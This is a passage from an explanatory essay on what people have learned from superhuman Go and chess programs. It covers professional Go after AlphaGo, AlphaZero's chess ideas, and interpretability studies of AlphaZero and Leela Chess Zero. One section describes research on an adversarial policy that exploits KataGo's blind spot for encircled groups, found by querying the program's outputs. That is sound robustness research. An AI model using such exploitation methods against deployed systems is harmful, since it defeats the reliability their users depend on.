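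The researchers also measured how early each game departed from every earlier game in their records. If the first nine moves had occurred before in that order but the first ten had not, the tenth move was novel. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, or 50 in this example. The index tends to fall over time because every new game adds to the known sequences. After 2016 it rose sharply, which means players were departing from known sequences sooner.

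New moves also became better. The table shows the average quality of moves, in points of win rate, relative to familiar moves before 2016. Its values are calculated from the coefficients that Shin and colleagues report, which adjust for the player and the move number.

| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

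Before 2016, novel moves were usually worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were only slightly worse on average. Because each game has only one first novel move among the sixty, these moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the average improvement. Their indirect effect could be larger, since a good new move changes the positions that follow. But the figures don't show that novelty caused most of the gain, and the researchers leave open whether it did.

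### Did players understand the moves or copy them?

All three studies use one Go program to judge players who had trained with similar programs, so a player who memorised a program's openings without understanding them would score higher. Some of the evidence from Choi and colleagues looks like copying. After 2017 players chose the program's first suggestion more often, and younger players' extra gain was larger for matching that suggestion than for matching any of its top five.

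Their results for later moves are consistent with this. Younger players gained 0.20 points more per move than older ones over the first 30 moves, but only 0.05 more over the first 180. If the two averages are comparable, younger players' advantage after move 30 was only 0.02 points per move, about a tenth of what it was before. Choi and colleagues attribute the larger early advantage to uncertainty, which is greatest at the start of a game. The opening may also be easier to memorise.

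Shin and colleagues tried several ways to separate copying from understanding. They first removed every move that matched KataGo's top choice, which left about 60 per cent of the data, and the remaining moves still improved. This excludes direct copies of that choice, but players could have memorised KataGo's second choice or a move recommended by Leela Zero.

Shin and colleagues also found that moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that appeared nowhere in the earlier records. They take this as evidence against memorisation, since nobody can memorise the best move in a position they have never seen. But a position that is new across the whole board can contain a familiar position in one corner. A player can memorise the best sequence for that corner and use it in hundreds of games that are otherwise different.

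A better test is how well players replied immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. These replies improved too, although someone who had memorised only the main line would not have had one ready. Players can also study common departures, so some of the replies may have been prepared. But memory becomes less useful as the number of possible departures grows, which makes a general sense of what the programs rate highly a more plausible explanation.

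Shin and colleagues generated 600,000 moves of AI play and inserted them into the records just before 2016. If professionals were only repeating new sequences they had seen a program play, many of their moves should no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed. The researchers conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation for the gains. This seems right, though they do not estimate how much it contributed.

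Game results provide a check that does not depend on a program's evaluations. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older players before 2017 and 58.5 per cent afterwards. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, as young players gained experience and older ones declined. With controls for ranking and other factors, the increase was 2.4 percentage points. The measured improvement in opening moves explained about a fifth of this increase, so younger players must have gained in other ways as well.

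Professional play also changed in the middle of the game, where memorised openings no longer help. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fights on different parts of the board depend on each other. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded how the prediction changed for every group of stones and every contested area. They assigned strong links to groups and areas whose predicted ownership changed together, and gave less weight to links between distant ones. Their measure of tension is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which is high when one move can affect many fights at once.

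Tension, which peaks in the middle of the game, was higher in professional games after 2016 than in the preceding years, and close to the level in Leela Zero's games. This suggests that professionals had become more willing to leave several fights unresolved, as the programs do. But tension began rising around 2008, after staying fairly steady from 1980. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of this rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone. That seems unlikely, because Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional play after the release of a later version of Crazy Stone. Something else must have started the trend, and AlphaGo and its successors may then have strengthened it.

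The same result may also help explain why Shin, Kim and Kim saw no improvement after about move fifty. If professionals now play more complicated middle games, they could have become more skilled while still making errors of the same size as before. This is a guess, because none of these studies compares players on middle-game positions of equal difficulty.

### Fewer openings

Players broke away from old corner sequences, but many of them moved to the same new ones. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves played in a corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Go players call the established sequences *joseki*. In principle, a joseki gives both sides an equal result, and players had refined hundreds of them over the centuries.

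The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total each year until 2017, after which their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. One pattern that almost nobody had played before came to account for 18.7 per cent. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the patterns' shares. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as it would if players had gone from using 200 equally common patterns to 20.

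This fits with the rise in novelty because Shin and colleagues looked at the order of moves on the whole board, while Choi and colleagues looked at single corners. Players can combine a few corner patterns into many new whole-board sequences.

The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs' moves come without reasons, a player needs great skill to understand a new pattern and continue from it. If they are right, the players who copied most were also those who understood most. But leading players also face each other more often and have more to lose from an inferior opening, which could also explain the difference.

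The convergence is partly a sensible response to better information. The new corner patterns are more balanced according to the programs, and if the old ones slightly favored one side, players lose only variety by dropping them. Professionals also spent less time on these patterns during games and more on the later stages, where preparation helps less.

Players' accounts suggest that they rely heavily on the programs. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who has led the world rankings in recent years, told an interviewer in 2021 that players used to replay their games together and argue about which moves were mistakes. He said the programs had made these discussions almost meaningless, because the win rate settles the question. Professionals now practise by reproducing the programs' moves as closely as possible, and openings have become more alike, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After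 AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a February 2026 MIT Technology Review feature from the Korean Go association in Seoul. Nobody seems to have measured whether players trained in this way are worse at explaining a move, or at finding one in positions they haven't prepared.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in 2026

A match in July 2026 tested what a decade of such training had achieved at the top level. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, starting with two handicap stones on the board. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the next two. He had estimated his chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent before the match, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026).

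Shin Jin-seo's preparation mattered a great deal. In the first game, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he struggled after KataGo approached a corner in a way he did not know, and he lost the rest of his lead through a later miscalculation. In the second game KataGo invaded early at a 3-3 point, and he chose a long corner sequence that professionals call the AlphaGo joseki. By move 53 the sequence had settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to create complications, and he won by 4.5 points. He used the memorised sequence as part of his own plan, but he also had to fight in the centre later in the game, where preparation could not guide him.

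Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would hardly have been enough. Chosun Online reports an estimate that the 2016 AlphaGo, which beat Lee 4–1, would need three stones to play KataGo on equal terms. Shin Jin-seo won with two. Taken at face value, this rough comparison suggests that he played better than that version of AlphaGo.

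That comparison is very loose. Three games are too few, and a player who does well with a handicap against one opponent may do worse against another. KataGo also had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin Jin-seo had five hours, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin noted that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which is how a strong human would try to overcome a handicap. After the match he said he still couldn't be confident of beating it regularly with two stones.

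### The amateur who beat a KataGo program

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games without a handicap against a KataGo-based program that ranked among the best on its server. He won by using a weakness he had learned from another program's games, not by playing better Go in the ordinary sense.

He belonged to a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave, who described the method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. During its search, the adversary queried KataGo's network to predict its replies. This required KataGo's outputs for the positions the adversary searched, but not KataGo's activations or gradients. The final version won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at a strength far above any human's, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary.

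The adversary places a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and gradually encloses the ring from outside. A human player would notice that the ring was running out of liberties. KataGo keeps predicting a win until it is too late to save the stones, and it loses the game as a result. Pelrine learned the plan by studying the adversary's games and carried it out without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap.

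Pelrine learned a rule rather than just an answer, because he could create a suitable ring in new games against an opponent that chose its own moves. The rule applies to KataGo and its relatives but would not help against a competent human player. The failure originates in the network, which Wu has suggested may judge a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. That procedure could go wrong when the stones form a loop. Checking this explanation properly would require looking at KataGo's internals, but Pelrine could win without knowing whether it was true.

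The weakness also affects how far one should trust KataGo's evaluations. Shin and colleagues relied on its win rates for 5.8 million moves, and those win rates can be completely wrong in positions with a ring. Such positions are rare in professional games, so they should hardly change the averages, but someone learning from a program's scores has no warning when a position is one of the exceptions.

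### AlphaZero's games and the rook's pawn

When AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, chess players had been using engines stronger than any human for more than a decade. Those engines gave them scores and lines for any position. Players could not query AlphaZero, so they had to rely on its games. DeepMind published ten in 2017 and about 200 a year later. It also gave Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, access to more than 2,000 unpublished games, which they used for their book *Game Changer* (2019).

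Sadler and Regan looked for recurring plans, much as John Nunn had divided endings into phases. The best known is the advance of the rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board. When Black had castled, with the king on g8 and pawns on f7, g6 and h7, AlphaZero as White often pushed its pawn from h2 to h6. A pawn on h6 keeps the king off g7 and protects any white piece that lands there, so Black has to watch for checkmate for the rest of the game. The advance can also help in an endgame. The black pawn on h7 is blocked, and if White captures it, the white pawn is two steps from becoming a queen.

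Long before AlphaZero, players attacked with the rook's pawn, mostly when the kings had castled on opposite sides and they hoped to open a path for the rook quickly. AlphaZero also used the advance to restrict the king slowly, and it often left the pawn on h6 for many moves. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation at that time seems to have given little weight to such lasting pressure, so players who followed its scores had little reason to try the plan.

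Chess players may therefore have learned something from these games that they had not learned from a strong engine's scores, but Go professionals improved little until they had a program to query. One likely reason for the difference is that chess players could test AlphaZero's ideas immediately. Sadler and Regan's readers could try the pawn advance in their own openings against the engine on their laptops and examine every reply. Go players in 2016 had no program strong enough for that.

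Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his style. It is harder to show how far it influenced other leading players. Counting rook-pawn advances before and after 2017 would not be enough, because players could have learned to push these pawns from other engines without seeing AlphaZero's games. Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's methods, began playing in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020.

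Chess professionals now prepare with both of these engines, and many think that preparation has gone too far. When both players have memorised the best moves, a game can reach an equal position before either has had to think. Players therefore often choose moves that an engine rates as slightly inferior but that the opponent is unlikely to have studied. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, worked with DeepMind in 2020 to test nine rule changes, including a ban on castling, that would make existing preparation useless. For much the same reason, Carlsen helped launch a tour in 2025 in which organisers draw the pieces' starting position at random.

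Some coaches also worry about what players fail to learn when an engine is always available. Vishnu Prasanna kept his student Gukesh Dommaraju away from engines until Gukesh was about grandmaster strength, so that he would learn to judge positions for himself. Gukesh became world champion in 2024, at 18. By then he was preparing with engines, as his rivals did, and one career is too little evidence to tell whether the early years without them helped.

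## The proposal to learn by reading the network, and the first studies of AlphaZero's internals

Go and chess players learned from the new programs by studying their moves, scores and displayed lines of play. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described another way to learn from a trained model in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). The post reported the ideas of Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, though Hubinger stressed that it gave his own interpretation of Olah's views.

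Olah proposed training a network to predict data, examining its internals to find out what it had learned, and leaving people to act on that knowledge. Olah's colleague Nick Cammarata named this "microscope AI". Olah explained that Google Translate gives its users translations, but a microscope would give them the knowledge of language that the network uses to produce those translations.

Olah was interested partly for reasons of safety, since a system that people only study takes no actions of its own. He doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that do act, and he expected more from using the same tools to check models for faults. Those doubts concern which systems people will build. For a microscope to teach people something that outputs could not, four claims have to be true:

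1. The network contains knowledge that no person has.
2. That knowledge has a form inside the network that researchers can find and read.
3. People can understand it and use it afterwards.
4. Studying outputs would not teach them the same thing for similar effort.

AlphaZero's results make it likely that its network contains new chess knowledge, though a program could also win by applying familiar ideas more accurately than people do. Olah was unusually optimistic that researchers could read such knowledge. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought they could eventually translate a network into code that people understand, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. A chess player couldn't use a program that long during a game, however. Olah had also noticed that more capable image classifiers tended to have clearer internal concepts.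 He guessed that this trend would continue until about human level, and that beyond it the concepts would remain clear but become alien to people. If he is right, people will find the concepts of superhuman systems the hardest to absorb.

### Could enough queries teach the same things?

The claim about outputs is the easiest to dispute. Someone who could query a chess network on every position would know the whole function it computes. If two networks have different weights but return the same outputs for every position, they play identical chess, so any difference between their internals is a fact about the networks, not the game. On this view, a student can read the internals to save work, as with Nim with several piles, or to learn about the network, but can't learn anything about chess that the outputs would never show.

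Casper and colleagues point out that, in practice, a student who can't see a network's internals has to guess which queries matter. Checking every chess position would take about 4 × 10³⁴ years, even at AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions per second. Internals might help by letting the student group positions that produce similar activations. But outputs can guide a search too, since the program that exposed KataGo's weakness to rings of stones used only KataGo's outputs.

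A network might also compute something that its outputs never show. Even a complete record of its outputs for every input would miss such knowledge, which challenges the argument even for a student with unlimited queries. Training does little to preserve this knowledge because it adjusts the network based only on its outputs, though some could survive as a by-product.

Finally, the steps between input and output might show why an answer is right. A complete record of outputs is only an enormous table, like the endgame databases from which John Nunn had to work out advice himself.

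A network's steps show how it reached an answer, but they may not give a reason to believe it. Suppose one program finds the sum of the first n odd numbers by adding 1 + 3 + 5 and so on, and another by multiplying n by itself. Only the second would teach a reader something that wasn't in the question, namely the rule that the sum is n squared. A few outputs from either program, such as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, suggest the same rule. Neither program contains the reason the rule holds, which is that each successive odd number of dots fits around two sides of a square of dots to make the next larger square. If training can lead to either kind of computation, a reader may find a useful rule in one network and nothing in another that plays just as well.

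### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In the first large study of AlphaZero's internals, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that had never seen a human game would still represent human concepts such as king safety. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was a co-author. They studied the network without its search.

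The network consists of 20 blocks, each of which adds something to the activations it receives. The researchers defined a concept as a function c that gives a number for every position. For example, c is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For each concept and each block, they fitted a probe

g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of activations after that block. They chose the weights w to make the squared difference between g(z) and c small, with a penalty λ|w| that pushes most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the weighted sum through a function that turns it into a probability. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000.

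Their concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as mobility and threats, and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether the opponent threatens mate in one. They repeated the procedure for networks saved at different points in a training run of one million steps. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to a network with random weights, to check that the probe was not computing the concepts entirely by itself.

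Many human concepts became easy to predict from the activations. For most of them, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, accuracy rose quickly from block to block early in the network and levelled off by about the tenth block. No block can hold more information about a position than the board does, as McGrath and colleagues note, but a block can arrange the information so that a simple weighted sum can extract it. The levelling off suggests that the later blocks choose moves or compute things that were not on the list of concepts.

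AlphaZero moved away from some human concepts. Its internal representations came to match Stockfish's measure of threats more closely during training, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger. AlphaZero may have developed a better concept of a threat, but the probe can't show what that concept is. The probe could read Stockfish's imbalance term, which adjusts the value of particular combinations of pieces, from the early blocks but not from the last one, and the term contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's value estimate. This may be a small case of a network computing something that its outputs don't express, although the concept came from Stockfish's programmers.

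The researchers also examined the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's total score were furthest off. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures because its search may stop halfway through an exchange, whereas Stockfish searches further when pieces are being captured. This would explain how the two programs divide work between evaluation and search, but it wouldn't help a chess player, since any player would notice that the queen could be taken.

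McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for patterns without labels. This method approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, so it describes each position as a sum of a few recurring patterns, or factors. People could recognise several factors, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. The unexplained factors could reflect new chess knowledge, by-products of the method, or both, and the study had no test to tell them apart.

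### Piece values, openings and Kramnik's analysis

Several of the study's other results came from outputs. To find out how much AlphaZero valued each piece, the researchers predicted its value estimate v from the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

where c now lists those five differences, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the values that beginners learn. When the researchers used Stockfish's broader concepts instead, material mattered early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats became important mainly after 32,000 steps. Anyone who could query the saved networks could repeat both analyses without seeing an activation.

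The policy output showed that AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed its choice. By contrast, almost everyone in the earliest recorded human games advanced the king's pawn two squares, and players later added other first moves.

McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared its replies in the Ruy Lopez opening. Black's two main third moves are a pawn move to a6 and a knight move to f6, which leads to the Berlin Defence. Two of the networks gave the pawn move a probability of more than 85 per cent, and the other two gave the knight move almost 90 per cent or more. Strong players today consider the moves equally good, and the researchers treat the split as some support for that opinion. The split also suggests that a strong preference in a single network may be an accident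 of training. These four networks don't illustrate two ways of computing the same function, because their outputs differ.

Kramnik studied AlphaZero's development from its games alone, before seeing the other results. He compared versions saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, using 100 games for each pair of successive versions. In his judgement, the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step version evaluated it soundly. He found the 64,000-step version better at evaluating attacks on the king, and the 128,000-step version better at identifying which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice and then defend.

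This is roughly the order the researchers had measured from the value estimates. An expert could therefore work out roughly what AlphaZero had learned, and when, by reading its games. Probing gave more exact timing and located each concept in particular blocks, which is useful for studying how networks learn but much less useful to a chess player. The table sorts the parts of the study by what people learned from them.

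| Part of the study | Access | About chess | About AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for human concepts | Internal | Nothing new, as people supplied the concepts | Where and when each concept becomes readable |
| Factors found without labels | Internal | Nothing so far | Much of the later computation has no description |
| Piece values | Output | Support for the usual values from a source that never saw human games | Material came before king safety |
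| Opening preferences | Output | Weak support for treating two replies in the Ruy Lopez as equal | Separate training runs settle on different moves |
| Kramnik's analysis | Output | No new principle in his published comments | The broad order in which its play improved |

### Why labelled probes miss unfamiliar concepts

A probe learns from labelled positions, so it can't find a concept that nobody has defined. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about statements such as "there is a black tile on e4", each of which needs its own probe.

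Probes can also miss a familiar concept if the researcher describes it in the wrong terms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an example from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, made many errors when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, which suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. These researchers could check their probes against a board they already understood, but researchers looking for a chess concept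 that people lack would have no known answer to check against and no obvious second set of labels to try.

A probe's errors can still give a hint, as with the changing measure of threats in AlphaZero, but someone then has to study the positions to work out what the network does differently. Schut and colleagues, who included several of the same DeepMind researchers, later tried to avoid the problem by finding concept vectors without human labels.

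Researchers have also probed other networks for human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a network of 270 million parameters, looking for directions in its internal representations that separate positions with a given human concept from positions without it. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, where the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, so some of its skill seems to depend on familiar arrangements. A student who extracted a rule from the network would need to check how far the rule held, and could do so by setting up unusual positions and looking at the outputs.

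### Learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Later researchers mostly studied Leela Chess Zero, because anyone can download its weights. Its recent networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. They have a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between squares. Each head uses a 64 × 64 table of numbers to set how much information each square receives from every other.

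Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network considers future moves when it runs once, without a search, or instead relies on patterns in the current position, such as a knight that attacks two pieces. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count every move by either side, so the rook move is the third.

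Their main method was activation patching. They changed each position slightly, such as by adding or removing one piece, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the correct move became much less likely, the original activations for that square had contained information important for choosing it.

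In the tenth layer, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than most others. Patching it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

They then found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in its table to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, whereas zeroing the other 4,095 together had much less effect. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

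The evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in these puzzles is strong. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was likely to be necessary, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary positions, and they do not describe exactly how the network looks ahead. Internal access was valuable because outputs alone would have made it hard to tell look-ahead from a very good sense of pattern. But the discovery is about the network, since chess players have always calculated ahead, and the researchers did not try to teach them anything. A player who wants to know the third move can get it from the network's outputs by playing the first two on the board and querying the network again.

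Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, where the evidence is weaker. He also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network evaluates both lines. Cruz could not say whether this was real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. His experiments, which again included no human players, took two days on a single consumer graphics card. Most of the effort in this kind of work goes into designing the experiments and interpreting the results.

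### Solutions that the network drops

Leela's network sometimes finds the right move partway through its computation and then outputs another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) discovered this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* using the logit lens. They stopped the computation after each of the 15 layers and passed the activations straight to the part of the network that selects a move, which gave them a move choice for every layer. Selecting puzzles by rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 that an intermediate layer solved but the full network got wrong.

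Of the puzzles whose solutions the network dropped, 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in more than two thirds of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present. The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they shifted the activations of a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72 per cent of the dropped puzzles but failed some that it had previously solved.

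This looks like the best support so far for the idea that a network can contain an answer its outputs don't express, but that depends on which output one consults. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training games, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. An ordinary user who lets the engine search for a while will therefore see the solution. Reading the layers explained why the network makes this mistake and could help programmers correct it. It gave players no new solutions, since the puzzles came with the answers.

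### Tracing a single move through the network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow a whole decision from the board to the move in BT4, a newer Leela network. They replaced the network's parts with sparse approximations similar to sparse autoencoders, which describe each step using a few active features. They then weakened or strengthened individual features to see how the move probabilities changed. Training the approximations took activations from 800 million squares, equivalent to 12.5 million boards, so reading a network can also require a great many queries.

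Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture a higher one. They found features that carry information to h7 about the support of White's bishop on d3, and strongly weakening these features reduced the mating move's probability to almost zero. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends. When they copied its activation to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn, the mating move's probability fell to 9.3 per cent.

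They also investigated why the network's probability of mate was not higher, using both its outputs and its internal representations. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn in place but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. A student with only the outputs could have identified this pawn as the cause by removing pieces one at a time.

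Lin and colleagues drew a further explanation from the network's internals. The pawn protects White's queen, and they say the network gives such defensive links too much weight. But when they directly changed the feature for exchanging queens, the probability of mate rose by less than four percentage points, compared with more than 60 when they removed the pawn. Their explanation may be right, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained.

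Three chess players scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent and how complex they seemed, and rated the new features as much more consistent than the network's individual neurons. The researchers did not test whether the players learned anything from the features. Most of the features the researchers describe would be familiar to any club player, such as an enemy knight, an exchange of queens or a threat of mate. They could not interpret others, and they list possible reasons, including errors in their approximation and people's limited ability to understand patterns that span the whole board. If people's limited ability is the cause, some of these features could be the alien concepts that Olah expected.

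Researchers seem to have looked inside Go networks less often. McGrath and colleagues cite a study that took concepts from written comments on Go games and looked for them in Go-playing programs. Sandmann and colleagues mention Haoxing Du's 2023 investigation of how Leela Zero handles ladders, which are long chases across the board whose result can depend on a single distant stone. Go players have known how to read ladders for centuries, so studying them, like studying look-ahead in chess, is more useful for explaining a program than for teaching its users.

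Some recent chess research examines networks that imitate people. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, which predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. It reports that the relevant computation moves to deeper layers as that level rises, and compares this with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead. Such a network might eventually help coaches understand what separates a club player from a master, but it is not a source of superhuman knowledge, because it learned to reproduce human play.

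Maia-3 uses an architecture called Chessformer, which has also made Leela stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features inside these networks that correspond to well-known ideas such as forks and pins, and others that correspond to "lesser-known patterns". The lesser-known patterns are the most promising for chess players to study, because they may not yet be part of ordinary teaching. The paper's stated aims are playing strength, prediction of human moves and interpretability, not teaching. Testing whether the patterns are useful to players would require an experiment with a control group that studies only the networks' outputs.

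## The grandmaster experiment: chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to use AlphaZero to teach grandmasters about chess, whereas most studies of chess networks have taught researchers about the networks. They searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people didn't have, picked positions that illustrate those concepts, and asked four of the world's best players to learn from the positions. A preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), came out about a year and a half before the journal article.

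The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* on the chess site Lichess. All four have held a world title, Hou in women's chess and Vachier-Lagrave in blitz. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero, so at least one of them knew its style of play well.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

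Schut and colleagues use M for machine knowledge, H for human knowledge, and M−H for machine knowledge that humans lack. They thought that people who study AlphaZero's games, as Sadler and Regan did when they described its rook-pawn advances, still interpret them using human knowledge and so tend to find ideas close to their own.

According to Schut and colleagues, a superhuman program's strength has three possible sources: computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge. It is hard to tell from a single position whether a move reflects such knowledge or computing power. A grandmaster who misses AlphaZero's move may lack the idea behind it, or may know the idea and overlook a reply several moves later. The distinction matters because people can learn an idea from examples but can't learn to examine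 80,000 positions a second, as AlphaZero does.

People may also be unable to understand some of M−H. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates machine concepts that people could grasp with effort or a good translation from "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. We can't use the grandmaster experiment to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien, because the researchers discarded any concept that seemed hard to teach.

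### From two lines of play to a vector

The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart in Elo, the chess rating system, so the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. They went through AlphaZero's games and, using only outputs, kept the positions where the two versions chose different moves. This left 3,974 positions, according to the preprint. Where the moves differed, the stronger version had probably learned something late in training, and what it learned late is likely to be complicated.

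They then ran AlphaZero's search on each position and compared the line it chose with one that it valued less or visited less often. They ignored pairs with nearly equal values and visit counts, since AlphaZero might have picked either line. For the remaining pairs, they recorded the network's activations after each move and looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

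Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations at step t of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is the list at the same step of the inferior line, and T is the length of the lines. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, as the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes did. As written, the formula has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to exclude this solution, for instance by requiring the left side to exceed the right by a fixed margin.

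Suppose a network had only three units and the margin were 1. After the first move, the activations in the chosen line exceed those in the inferior line by (2, 3, −1). The vector with the smallest L1 norm that meets this condition is (0, ⅓, 0), which uses only the second unit. After the next move, the differences are (2, −1, 1). The second unit is now less active in the chosen line, and the vector with the smallest L1 norm that meets both conditions is (½, 0, 0). The first unit would represent whatever the chosen line has more of throughout.

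A line of ten moves gives only ten inequalities for a layer of 16,384 units, so a huge number of vectors would satisfy them. To narrow the choice, the researchers added inferior lines that branch off after successive moves. They also reversed the inequality for some plans, because a good plan may work by preventing something. With labelled examples, the same method could find vectors for concepts that people already know.

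A vector derived from one position might apply only to that position, so the researchers searched for prototypes, which are other positions that satisfy the same inequalities. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are massed near Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

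### Testing the concepts on a student network

To find out whether a concept was teachable, the researchers first tried it on a network. As a student they took an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that could play chess but agreed with the final version's favourite move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes by reducing

Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

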